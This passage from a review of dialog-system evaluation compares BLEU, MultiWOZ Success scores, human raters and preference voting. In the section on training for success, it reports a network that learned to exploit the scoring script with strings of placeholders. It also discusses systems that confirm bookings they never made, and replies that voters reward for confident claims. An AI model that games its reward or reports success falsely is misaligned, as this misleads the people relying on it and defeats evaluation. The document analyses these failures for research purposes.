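Two studies tested Liu and colleagues' expectation that BLEU would work better for the last component of a pipeline. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) examined natural language generation (NLG) using 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels. Systems generated each sentence from a list of facts, such as a name, an area and a price range. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for naturalness, quality and informativeness, meaning whether it gives all the useful information in the list. A missing price would lower the informativeness rating, so this rating comes closer to measuring whether a system achieves its goal than a rating of how appropriate a reply is.

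BLEU-4 had Spearman correlations with informativeness of only 0.18, 0.08 and 0.09 on the three data sets. For one system, the number of words in a sentence predicted its informativeness slightly better than any version of BLEU did. The workers gave 6 out of 6 to the sentence "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", for which the human reference was "the donatello has internet". The word-overlap metrics, rescaled to the same range, averaged 1.4 for that sentence.

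BLEU was more useful for finding bad sentences. Its correlation with human ratings of informativeness was 0.41 among sentences rated 1 or 2, against 0.07 among the rest. Low ratings made up at most 7% of the data, so the stronger correlation among them hardly affected the overall figure. On each data set, the system with higher average word-overlap scores also had the higher average informativeness rating, though the difference in ratings was not significant on the smallest set. Novikova and colleagues conclude that such metrics can help developers compare systems and find failures. They also list a sentence's contribution to task success among the measures that researchers should add.

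Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, concluded more favourably that automatic metrics correlate more strongly with human ratings in task-oriented dialog than in chat. They asked 18 people to rate 100 sentences from each of two restaurant data sets on how appropriate each was for the content the system had to express, and kept the ratings of the 11 who agreed most with one another. The conclusion holds for METEOR, whose Spearman correlations were 0.30 and 0.35, compared with 0.19 and 0.06 in Liu and colleagues' original Twitter and Ubuntu results.

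BLEU's correlation with human judgement depends on the coefficient used. On the first data set, which came from the second dialog-state tracking competition, BLEU-4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 but a Spearman correlation of −0.32. On the other data set, the Pearson correlation was 0.26 and the Spearman correlation was 0.11, which was not significant. The coefficients probably differ because most sentences received the top mark. A few plainly bad sentences with low scores on both measures can produce a high Pearson correlation. Spearman's coefficient depends much more on the order of the many nearly perfect sentences, where trivial changes of wording may affect BLEU scores and human ratings differently. Sharma and colleagues recommend METEOR in place of BLEU and call for harder data sets.

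They attribute the negative figures to the first data set having only one reference per input, while the other has two. Novikova and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation well, because their correlations with informativeness were highest on the data set with two references per input and lower on the two with more than five. They suspect that unweighted references let almost any wording score well, which is the problem deltaBLEU addresses. Extra references seem to help if someone has checked their quality, but they don't guarantee a good metric even in a narrow domain.

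In both studies the system received the correct content as input, so the sentences provide no evidence about a network that has to decide whether to ask for the party size or confirm the booking. Dodge and colleagues were writing about systems that have to make such decisions.

### Metrics that learn from people

Lowe and colleagues' own proposal was ADEM, a metric trained to predict human ratings. A neural network turns the conversation, the reference and the system's reply into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the score is

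$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top} M \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top} N \hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}.$$

The first product measures how well the reply suits the conversation, and the second measures how closely it resembles the reference. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rescale the result to a range of 1 to 5. Training on 2,872 rated replies adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to minimize the squared error. On 616 other replies, ADEM's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.43. A version given only the conversation reached 0.37, and one given only the reference reached 0.35, so the reference was no more informative than the conversation, which BLEU ignores.

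A developer needs a metric that works on new systems. To test whether ADEM does, Lowe and colleagues left out one source of replies during training, then measured how well ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings of replies from that source. The correlation averaged 0.15 and was 0.03 for one retrieval program. Part of the drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality than a mixture does. Even so, much of ADEM's success seems to come from recognising which kind of system wrote a reply.

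Later metrics do not need a reference response. FED, which Ji and colleagues included in their comparison, uses a pretrained chat network and calculates how much more likely the network is to continue the conversation with a positive remark than with a negative one. Its correlation with the workers' overall scores was 0.59 or 0.53, depending on the size of the network, and it was best at detecting repetition (0.84). USR, which combines three scores from another pretrained network, had an overall correlation of −0.23. With ten systems, only correlations above about 0.63 are statistically significant, so FED's overall result is encouraging but not significant.

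The language-model judges that developers used by 2026 can detect when two differently worded confirmations mean the same thing and when a confirmation gives the wrong day, so they can avoid several of BLEU's faults. But when teams validate such a judge against human satisfaction, high agreement shows only that the model predicts what people like, which may not be what achieves the customer's goal.

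### What researchers asked the raters

None of these studies measured whether a system achieves goals, though critics often cite them as proof that BLEU cannot show this. The volunteers in Liu and colleagues' study judged whether a reply was reasonable in its context. Even in the Ubuntu conversations, where somebody had a technical problem, nobody checked whether the advice solved it. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded systems with task-completion labels, since those labels already provide a way to test them.

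A weak correlation between BLEU and ratings says little about BLEU and success unless ratings and success are themselves closely related. If $r_{BR}$ is the correlation of BLEU with ratings and $r_{RS}$ that of ratings with success, the correlation of BLEU with success can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{BR}\, r_{RS} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{BR}^2)(1 - r_{RS}^2)}.$$

If BLEU correlates with ratings at 0.14, the corrected Twitter figure, and ratings correlate with success at 0.5, then BLEU's correlation with success could be anywhere from −0.79 to 0.93. A correlation near 0.93 is hard to believe, given what the formula for BLEU leaves out, but the rating studies do not exclude it. If ratings correlated with success at 0.95, the range would narrow to −0.18 to 0.44.

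Dodge and colleagues concede that a good BLEU score at least shows that a system's language fits the conversation, and the studies bear more directly on this claim. The volunteers and crowd workers rated how well replies fit, and BLEU barely predicted their ratings of single chat replies. It was better at ranking closely related systems, but it could rank systems of different designs in nearly the reverse of people's order of preference.

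## Studies comparing BLEU with task success

To test directly whether BLEU tracks task success, researchers have to score the same systems on both. They have mostly done so with MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 typed conversations between tourists and clerks at an information centre in Cambridge (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018).

### What the MultiWOZ scores measure

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, crowd workers played both the tourist and the clerk, with the clerk as the wizard. Each tourist received a goal. In one sample goal, the tourist needs a four-star hotel with wifi in the centre, for three people and five nights from Monday, and a table at 18:30 in a moderately priced restaurant in the same area. The restaurant should serve Australasian food or, failing that, British, and the tourist must get a reference number for each booking. Budzianowski and colleagues set aside for testing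 1,000 conversations in which the clerk had fully met the goal.

A system under test answers every tourist message in these transcripts. BLEU compares the replies with the clerk's and serves as the measure of fluency. Two other scores apply to whole dialogs, and Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) define them precisely in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*:

- **Inform** is the share of dialogs in which, for every part of the goal (such as the hotel and the restaurant), the last venue or train the system offered meets the tourist's constraints.
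- **Success** is the share of dialogs that pass the Inform test and in which the system also mentioned every detail the tourist had to find out, such as a phone number.

Many papers add the three numbers together, with BLEU on its scale of 0 to 100:

$$\text{Combined} = \frac{\text{Inform} + \text{Success}}{2} + \text{BLEU}.$$

*Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (2019) used this sum both to choose which version of a network to keep and to report results. If Inform stays the same, one extra point of BLEU offsets a two-point drop in Success, which is 20 more failed dialogs in a test set of 1,000.

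Before computing BLEU, researchers replace names, times and similar values with placeholders, so that a system doesn't lose points for recommending a different but equally suitable restaurant. The placeholders can also hide mistakes. If they replace days, times and party sizes, Reply A from the booking example and its reference both become "your table for COUNT at TIME on DAY is booked", and Reply A scores 1 despite giving the wrong day. Success would miss this mistake too, because it depends on which restaurant the system offered and which details it mentioned, and the MultiWOZ database does not record which tables are free. Success is closer to the customer's goal than BLEU is, but it does not verify a booking.

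### Training a network for success

BLEU and Success diverged most clearly in an experiment that Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) reported in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They first trained networks to imitate the clerks and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In each round, the network answered every tourist message in a recorded dialog, and a script set the reward by checking the replies for Success.

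In the baseline design, each word is a separate choice that the reward can influence. In the new design, the network reads the conversation $c$, picks a code $z$ consisting of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, and then words the reply $x$ from the code:

$$p(x, z \mid c) = p(z \mid c)\; p(x \mid z).$$

Training for success changes only the first factor, so the network can learn to say different things but keeps the phrasing it learned from the clerks. The table gives the results, with the combined score calculated from the other columns.

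| Network | BLEU | Inform (%) | Success (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 18.9 | 71.3 | 61.0 | 85.0 |
| Word by word, then trained for success | 1.4 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| With codes, imitation only | 19.1 | 68.0 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| With codes, then trained for success | 12.8 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 93.8 |

Success rose by about 20 points in both designs, but BLEU fell. A developer choosing by BLEU would have kept the less successful version each time, and one choosing by the combined score would have done the same for the word-by-word network.

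For the word-by-word network, the low BLEU score was a correct warning, while the high Success score was misleading. After training for success, the network replied with strings of placeholders. When a tourist gave a day and an arrival time for a train, it named the train, gave the day twice and repeated the train's number three more times. Zhao and colleagues explain that it had learned to exploit the scoring script by listing as many items as possible. BLEU also distinguished between the two networks trained for success, which Success did not.

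The network with codes provides better evidence against BLEU, because its replies remained readable. In the same train conversation, it gave the departure and arrival places and times and offered to book. Its perplexity on the clerks' replies rose only from 4.05 to 5.22, while the word-by-word network's rose from 3.98 to 17.11. Its BLEU score may have fallen partly because its wording got worse, but BLEU also penalizes a reply that tells the tourist more than the clerk did.

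Before any training for success, BLEU and Success went together. Three versions of the network with codes imitated the clerks poorly, scoring 7.5 to 13.7 on BLEU and 23% to 46% on Success. The baseline and two better imitators scored about 19 on BLEU and 48% to 61% on Success. BLEU seems to track success when systems differ mainly in how well they copy the clerks, and to stop tracking it once a system learns to do something the clerks did not.

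### Thirteen systems scored the same way

Zhao and colleagues' experiment establishes that BLEU and Success can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. Comparing many published systems might show that, and most papers on MultiWOZ report both scores. Nekvinda and Dušek found that the published figures were not comparable. They obtained or regenerated the replies of 13 systems and scored them all with one set of scripts. These are five of the results:

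| System | BLEU, published | BLEU, rescored | Success, published (%) | Success, rescored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 16.6 | 16.4 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | 17.0 | 17.6 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| UniConv | 19.8 | 18.1 | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| SFN | 16.3 | 14.1 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LAVA | 12.0 | 10.8 | 94.8 | 93.5 |

According to the published figures, UniConv succeeded slightly more often than SFN. The rescored figures put it almost 24 points behind.

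The BLEU scores differed because research groups had five ways of inserting placeholders, and each group applied its own to the reference replies. Among replies that contain placeholders, only 17.5% were identical under all five. Switching to another group's references changed a system's score by up to about two points and could change the ranking. For example, UBAR scored higher than a system called MarCo on one set of references (17.6 to 17.3) and lower on another (16.3 to 19.0).

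The Success scores differed mainly because the scripts used different criteria for whether the system had offered a suitable venue. The reply contains only a placeholder for the venue's name, so a script has to search the database using what the system has recorded of the tourist's wishes. Suppose the system missed that the tourist wants an expensive restaurant, and the search returns ten restaurants, four of them expensive. The original script picks one of the ten at random, so the system passes 40% of the time. Some groups' scripts pass it because at least one of the ten is suitable. Nekvinda and Dušek's script fails it because not all ten are suitable. Other scripts used some of the correct answers during the test, which explains UBAR's high published figure.

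The clerks' own replies score below 100% on Success, although the test set contains only dialogs in which the clerk met the goal. They scored 82.3% in Zhao and colleagues' paper, 90.9% under Nekvinda and Dušek's standard script and 96.6% under a lenient version of that script. A difference of a few points between two systems from different papers is therefore no evidence that one of them serves more tourists.

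The rescored figures allow a fairer comparison of BLEU with Success. Seven of the 13 systems work out for themselves what the tourist wants, and across these the Pearson correlation between the two scores is −0.23. The other six receive the correct wishes as input. Their correlation is −0.53, or −0.21 without LAVA, which had the lowest BLEU score and the highest Success. None of these correlations is statistically significant, and a moderate positive relationship is hard to rule out with so few systems. Among these 13, though, BLEU would not have helped a developer pick a system with high Success.

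LAVA, SFN and a third system, HDNO, all used reinforcement learning. HDNO reached 83.4% on Success with a BLEU score of 17.8, above the average for the 13 systems, so training for success does not have to lower BLEU much. But HDNO's language was very monotonous, with only 315 different three-word sequences in its replies, compared with 25,212 in the clerks'.

### Language models with their own style

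Large language models can handle MultiWOZ conversations with only instructions and a few examples, so they have much less chance to pick up the clerks' phrasing. *DARD* (Gupta, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 3.0 passes each of the tourist's requests to another copy with instructions for that topic, such as hotels or restaurants. The table compares it with Mars, an earlier network trained on the MultiWOZ conversations.

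| System | BLEU | Inform (%) | Success (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.0 agents | 9.5 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 101.3 |
| Mars | 19.9 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 103.4 |

By these figures, the Claude agents would meet the goals of 100 more tourists in every 1,000 than Mars would. Mars still has the higher combined score because its BLEU score is 10.4 points higher, while its average of Inform and Success is only 8.35 points lower.

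One of the Claude conversations shows how a more detailed reply can lose BLEU points. A tourist asks for a table for five on Wednesday at 19:45. The clerk had answered "you got it" and given a reference number. Claude gives the reference number and also confirms the restaurant, day, time and number of people, and its BLEU score is 10.93 out of 100. Many customers would probably prefer Claude's reply because it lets them check the details. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) found a similar effect in six languages. The language models' replies were 24% to 73% longer than the references, and their BLEU scores ranged from 22.6 to 34.5. Networks trained on the data, which had learned the references' style and length, scored 26.8 to 46.4.

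Other systems besides Claude combine low BLEU scores with high Success. In *DarwinTOD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list two that were tested on an earlier version of MultiWOZ: AutoTOD, with a BLEU score of 10.4 and Success of 84.4%, and ProTOD, with 8.9 and 83.3%. But their own system, which uses GPT-5.1 and revises its written strategies after each conversation, has the highest scores in the list on both measures, with 22.9 and 96.2%. They took the other systems' figures from the original papers, so small differences in the list mean little.

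Further training can also improve both scores. In *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the work among three agents, which identify the topic, record the tourist's wishes and write the reply. They then trained the agents on pairs of better and worse outputs, which raised BLEU from 14.8 to 18.7 and Success from 75.4% to 82.8%. They also report the effect of training one agent at a time. For trains, training the agent that records the tourist's wishes raised Success from 78.4% to 83.2% and BLEU from 14.9 to 16.7. Training the agent that writes the reply then raised BLEU to 19.5 but left Success at 83.2%. BLEU can therefore rise without any gain in Success, though the improvement in both scores from better tracking of the tourist's wishes suggests that BLEU reflects some of what matters for the task.

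### Customers who do not react

All the Success scores so far come from replayed conversations, in which the tourist's next message answers the clerk, not the system. In an example from *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022), a tourist asks for Indian food and the system asks which part of town they prefer. The clerk had asked about price, so the tourist replies "Expensive would be great."

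Replaying recorded conversations to test a system can make a good system fail. When many museums were suitable, some clerks recommended one immediately and others first asked what the tourist preferred. If the system asks but the clerk had recommended a museum, the tourist's next message is about a museum the system never named. The system sees the clerk's recommendation in the transcript, so it has no reason to name a museum later, and the dialog counts as a failure. Gupta, Ravichandran and colleagues looked at conversations in which the networks they had trained on MultiWOZ failed and Claude succeeded. In 52% of them, the trained network never named a venue, which they attribute to this problem. Claude avoided it because its instructions told it to recommend a venue and ask about preferences in the same reply. Part of Claude's advantage in Success may therefore come from instructions that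 happen to suit the test, and a live customer might have noticed less difference between the systems.

Replay can also make a bad conversation pass. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a tourist asks for help finding a place to stay, and the system immediately gives one hotel's address, postcode and phone number. The system's replies do not fit the rest of the conversation, but the dialog counts as a success because all the required details appear somewhere in it.

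Cheng and colleagues replaced the replay with a simulated user, a language model that receives the tourist's goal and responds to what the system says. They tested three systems with both methods. The BLEU scores come from the replay, because conversations with the simulated user have no reference replies.

| System | BLEU | Success, replayed user (%) | Success, simulated user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
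| MTTOD | 19.5 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| UBAR | 19.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| PPTOD | 18.4 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

Success was 6 to 9 points higher with the simulated user than with the replayed user, so the test probably caused many of the failures in the replay. BLEU ranks the three systems in the same order as Success with the replayed user. With the simulated user, UBAR overtakes MTTOD on Success, but its one-point lead is too small to mean much. All three systems learned from the same conversations, and Cheng and colleagues reimplemented them with the same data processing, so BLEU might be expected to do relatively well here.

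Cheng and colleagues also attribute some low BLEU scores to the replay. They point out that 4,686 of MTTOD's 7,372 replies scored below 1 out of 100, although the overall score was 19.5. A reply to the wrong question will share few words with the clerk's reply. But BLEU without smoothing often gives single replies a score of 0, so many of these replies may have been good.

Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train MTTOD and the simulated user together, with Success as the reward, and Success rose to 97.1%. The two programs may have adapted to each other, so real tourists might not fare as well. The wording also got worse, as it had in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. When asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the system began its answer with "Cote is cb21uf", which is the restaurant's name followed by its postcode. BLEU was not available, so Cheng and colleagues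 detected the decline by using a separate language model to measure how predictable each reply was.

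## Small panels and crowds rating replies

A human reader can tell that something is wrong with the sentence "Cote is cb21uf", but a script that only looks for the postcode will accept it. Human readers can also recognise a good reply that shares no words with the recorded one. The builders of the end-to-end systems of 2015 relied on such readers, but Dodge and colleagues objected that the readers were too few and judged only the language.

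### Two hundred questions and four judges

The "very few human scores" in that complaint come from Vinyals and Le. Besides their helpdesk network, they trained one on film subtitles and compared it with CleverBot, an online chatbot that they describe as rule-based. They picked 200 questions, and four people chose the better answer to each or declared a tie. A verdict counted if at least three of the four agreed. The judges preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60. They declared a tie on 20 and disagreed on the remaining 23.

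Even a test this small can establish a preference. If the judges had liked both programs equally, each of the 157 questions with a winner would have been a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 97 to 60 would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=97}^{157}\binom{157}{k}\,2^{-157} \approx 0.004.$$

The judges were not guessing. At least three of the four agreed on 177 of the 200 questions (88.5%), compared with the 62.5% expected if each had picked at random between the two answers.

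The votes do not show how many answers were right. When asked "What's thirty plus forty?", the network answered "Sixty?" and CleverBot answered "What should we talk about?" The judges disagreed about which was better, but if three of them had chosen "Sixty?", the network would have won the question with a wrong answer. Vinyals and Le also print the answers to "How many legs does a centipede have?", but not the judges' verdict. The network said eight, while CleverBot said that the number varies from thirty to two hundred, which is much closer to the truth. Questions like these have definite answers, so a tester could have counted correct answers as well as votes.

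For the helpdesk network, Vinyals and Le report no judges' ratings. They give the perplexity of 8 mentioned earlier, which comes from the formula

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid \text{the words before } w_t)\right),$$

where $w_1, \ldots, w_N$ are the words that people actually wrote. A perplexity of 8 means that the network gave the actual next word a probability of 1/8 on (geometric) average. A network can lower its perplexity by getting better at predicting greetings and stock questions, and the formula contains nothing about whether anyone's computer ends up working.

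The only other evidence is three sample sessions, about remote access, a crashing browser and a forgotten password. Vinyals and Le describe the sessions as simulated, so when the person playing the customer says "now it works", there may have been no fault to repair. In the browser session, the network's replies include an offer to take remote control of the machine and later "its done", although the network can only produce text. Vinyals and Le call their results modest and acknowledge that reading samples, asking judges and computing perplexity all have obvious drawbacks.

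### What other raters saw

In their introduction, Dodge and colleagues list two other studies under crowdsourcing, although only one used a crowd. That study, from 2011, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare replies from pairs of programs. For each pair, it used 200 tweets, and three workers chose the better of the two replies to each tweet. Their instructions said that a good reply stays on the tweet's topic and makes sense as a response.

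The other study, *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (Shang, Lu and Li, 2015), used a panel of five people with at least three years' experience of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They read replies from five programs to 110 posts, in random order, and imagined that they had written the posts. They marked a reply unsuitable if it was ungrammatical, illogical or irrelevant, neutral if it was very general or would fit only in a particular situation, and suitable if it was plainly a natural response.

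The best network's replies were 39.3% suitable, 37.1% neutral and 23.6% unsuitable. Shang and colleagues say in their abstract that the network responds appropriately to over 75% of posts, which is true only if neutral replies count as appropriate. Agreement among the labelers was between 0.25 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for the worst program, whose mistakes were easy to spot.

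In one example, somebody posts during a football match that Italy always has eight players in its own penalty area, and a reply says that the score is still 0:0. The reply is labeled neutral because it would be suitable if the score were 0:0, and the labeler does not have to check whether it was. By the same rule, "your table for six is booked" is acceptable whether or not the booking exists.

### Sampling error

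Sampling error is the easiest problem with small panels to quantify. In Vinyals and Le's comparison, the network won 61.8% of the 157 questions that had a winner. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.618 \times 0.382 / 157}$, or 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 69%. That is enough to conclude that the network was ahead, but not to estimate its lead precisely.

The interval covers chance in the choice of questions, as if Vinyals and Le had drawn them at random from some larger collection, but leaves out chance in the choice of judges. Suppose the same four people judged everything, and the share of questions on which a person prefers the network varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then about

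$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{4} + \frac{0.618 \times 0.382}{157}} = 0.063,$$

and the interval widens to between 49% and 74%, which includes an even split. Asking the same four people more questions shrinks only the second term. With 40 judges and the same 157 questions, the interval would be 54% to 70%.

More judges are not always better, though. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) compares language model rankings built from several collections of votes. A ranking based on 3,355 judgements by 58 experts, mostly graduate students, was much more robust than those from crowdsourced platforms, one of which supplied 57,477 votes.

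### Getting the same result twice

Bordes and colleagues considered crowdsourced tests hard to reproduce, but others at the time considered them easier to reproduce than laboratory tests. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016) used Mechanical Turk instead of a laboratory partly because other researchers could repeat the experiment more easily, although it acknowledges that laboratory raters usually agree with one another more. Both views are reasonable, because anyone can post the same job again, but different people will take it, and some of them may not read the replies.

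*A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) notes that paid test subjects can bias the results. Volunteers were worse in the chat system competition described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). They talked to the systems through Facebook Messenger and Telegram and then rated them. One volunteer typed "Bye" over and over and gave the conversation 5 out of 5. So many conversations were senseless or offensive, or ignored the instructions, that the organisers discarded all the volunteers' ratings and used those of paid workers.

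Paid workers can also distort a result. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, put Vinyals and Le's 200 questions to a set of newer chatbots and had at least three Mechanical Turk workers compare each pair of answers. The chatbot Blender beat every other program except a much simpler network, which narrowly beat it. When Lee and colleagues read the votes behind this odd result, they found 54 in which a worker had chosen the clearly worse answer. All 54 came from seven workers, whose choices tended to go against everyone else's.

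The ranking also depended on how Lee and colleagues counted the votes. Blender came first, ahead of two sets of human-written answers, when they ranked systems by the number of opponents beaten. It came fourth and fifth under two statistical methods that also account for the strength of the opponents. Agreement between workers was low throughout, at 0.1 to 0.5, but they could still find statistically significant differences between systems because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of votes.

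Each judgement in these tests cost one cent. Comparing every pair of ten systems on 200 questions, with three workers judging each pair of replies, takes 27,000 judgements, or 270 dollars. Adding an eleventh system costs another 60 dollars. Comparing two systems took less than 25 minutes on average. Dodge and colleagues complained that human ratings do not easily scale. For single replies, these figures make that objection weaker than it may have seemed in 2015, but a developer who wants to test hundreds of versions a day still needs an automatic measure.

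Ji and colleagues give the best answer to the complaint about repeatability. In their experiment, each crowd worker had six conversations of at least ten messages and rated each one immediately afterwards. Five were with real chatbots, and the other was with a deliberately bad one that picked replies at random from other conversations and replaced some of their words. The workers did not know which was which. Ji and colleagues then tested whether each worker had rated the bad chatbot significantly lower than the others, and threw out the ratings of those who had not.

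The usual check requires workers to give a high rating to something known to be good, so a careless worker can pass by rating everything highly. Such a worker fails this check, which also doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because workers don't have to agree with one another. In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second 139 of 248. Pairs of workers who passed mostly had fairly similar ratings, while agreement between those who failed was close to random. More than a third of the workers across the two runs therefore gave ratings little better than noise, which may explain some of the trouble in earlier studies.

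Ji and colleagues also corrected for strict and lenient workers by subtracting each worker's average rating from that worker's ratings and dividing by the standard deviation of those ratings. The systems' overall scores in the two runs were almost perfectly correlated. Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and when Ji and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a significant difference, 82% of the conclusions were the same in both runs. In a third run, workers discussed a set topic instead of choosing their own, and the overall scores still had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the first run.

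### What more raters cannot fix

Better methods can therefore deal with sampling error and poor repeatability, but they do not change what the raters are judging. Ji and colleagues' workers had no task to complete, and none of the seven statements they rated was about achieving a goal.

Ji and colleagues encourage researchers to change the list of statements. A tester could give the workers a booking to make and add the statement "the chatbot booked what I asked for". This would catch a system that confirms a table for four when the worker asked for six, but not one that confirms the right table without booking it. Every worker would believe the confirmation, so hiring more workers would make the average rating more precise without revealing the missing booking.

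Comparing two systems with each other creates a further difficulty. The usual way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each system $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$ and the probability that raters prefer system A to system B is

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the differences between the systems' strengths, so adding 5 to every strength leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes therefore cannot show whether the systems are all good or all bad. A system that solves 20% of customers' problems could win the same share of the votes against one that solves 10% as a system that solves 90% wins against one that solves 80%.

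Jannach and Manzoor (2020), in *End-to-End Learning for Conversational Recommendation*, looked at two movie recommenders whose developers had reported good results from human raters. DeepCRS's developers asked ten people to rank its replies against those of an older network and of the person in the original conversation, and DeepCRS ranked above the older network. KBRD's developers asked ten people to rate from 1 to 3 how well its replies followed from the conversation so far. KBRD averaged 1.99, about 15% more than DeepCRS.

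Jannach and Manzoor ran both systems on 70 recorded conversations and asked raters whether each reply was meaningful at that point. A reply failed if, for example, it repeated a question or recommended the movie the customer had just mentioned. The table gives the results. The figures for replies other than chit-chat were calculated from the published counts.

| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Replies judged | 399 | 359 |
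| Meaningful replies | 69% | 58% |
| Meaningful among chit-chat replies | 85% | 87% |
| Meaningful among other replies | 62% | 49% |
| Meaningful recommendations | 60% | 55% |
| Conversations with no bad reply | 5 of 70 | 5 of 70 |

Neither DeepCRS nor KBRD looks ready for customers, although each had beaten a rival in its developers' tests. Both did best at chit-chat, which often meant answering "hello" or "thank you". DeepCRS made no meaningful recommendation in 25 of the 70 conversations, and KBRD made none in 20. Overall, KBRD did worse than DeepCRS, but the raters used by KBRD's developers had found the reverse.

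The ranking of the two systems is uncertain. One of the researchers rated both systems, but the second rater was a different outsider for each. Nine of the 70 recorded conversations were also defective, for example because the customer had not understood the instructions. But the two raters agreed on about 93% of replies for each system, and the failure rates are too high for these problems to explain.

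The re-examination used even fewer raters than the original tests, but it was much more informative for a prospective user because its question had an absolute answer. It still did not measure task success, since nobody asked for a movie, watched it and reported back.

### Chit-chat, where the raters' opinion counts

If a system is only meant to provide enjoyable chat, asking people whether they enjoyed the conversation comes close to measuring success directly. In the ConvAI2 competition, paid workers chatted with each system and answered the question "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The winning system, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11, and the runner-up, from Hugging Face, scored 2.68. Human partners scored 3.48.

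The automatic measures had put Hugging Face first by a wide margin, so Dinan and colleagues checked the workers' preference for Lost in Conversation. Two annotators rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which system was which, and both agreed with the workers. Their comments suggested that this was because the Hugging Face system asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. None of the automatic measures had detected this. One of them, a count of words shared with the recorded reply, would have given first place to a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like".

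Dodge and colleagues could accept all of this, since they argued that human ratings measure chit-chat ability. The same habit can have a different value in a goal-oriented system. A restaurant system that asks about cuisine, area, price and party size may be tedious to talk to, but it needs the answers to find a table.

The defence is stronger when raters have had a whole conversation than when they read single replies, as they did in the 2011 and 2015 studies. Lee and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations. A rater who sees one reply at a time cannot notice that a system has asked the same thing three times or claimed two different jobs.

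### Votes on today's chatbots

Preference voting has since become one of the main ways to rank language models. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, users enter a request and vote on replies from two models, whose names are revealed only after the vote. The site uses the votes to produce a public leaderboard. Voters can also mark both replies as bad, which *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) treats separately from a tie in its analysis. This option records some information about absolute quality that a plain comparison loses. Vinyals and Le's judges could have used it to reject both answers to the sum.

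With so many votes, sampling error is small, so researchers can measure what influences voters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) lists the traits that Arena's voters rewarded most. Structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and examples and confident statements (0.10 each). Voters tended to reject replies that were concise (−0.09) or admitted limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). Although voters reward accuracy, a system that admits it could not confirm a booking may lose votes to one that confidently claims the booking is confirmed.

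Another recent analysis uses Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes in French and added the differences in style between the two replies to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$, such as bold text, reply A has than reply B, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. With all the features included, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and a reply with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety had 16.8% higher odds. If two replies are otherwise evenly matched, this means a chance of winning of about 53% for the one with more bold text, or 54% for the one with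 more varied vocabulary, instead of 50%.

Effects of that size hardly matter in a single vote, but a model that uses heavy formatting in all its replies benefits every time. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

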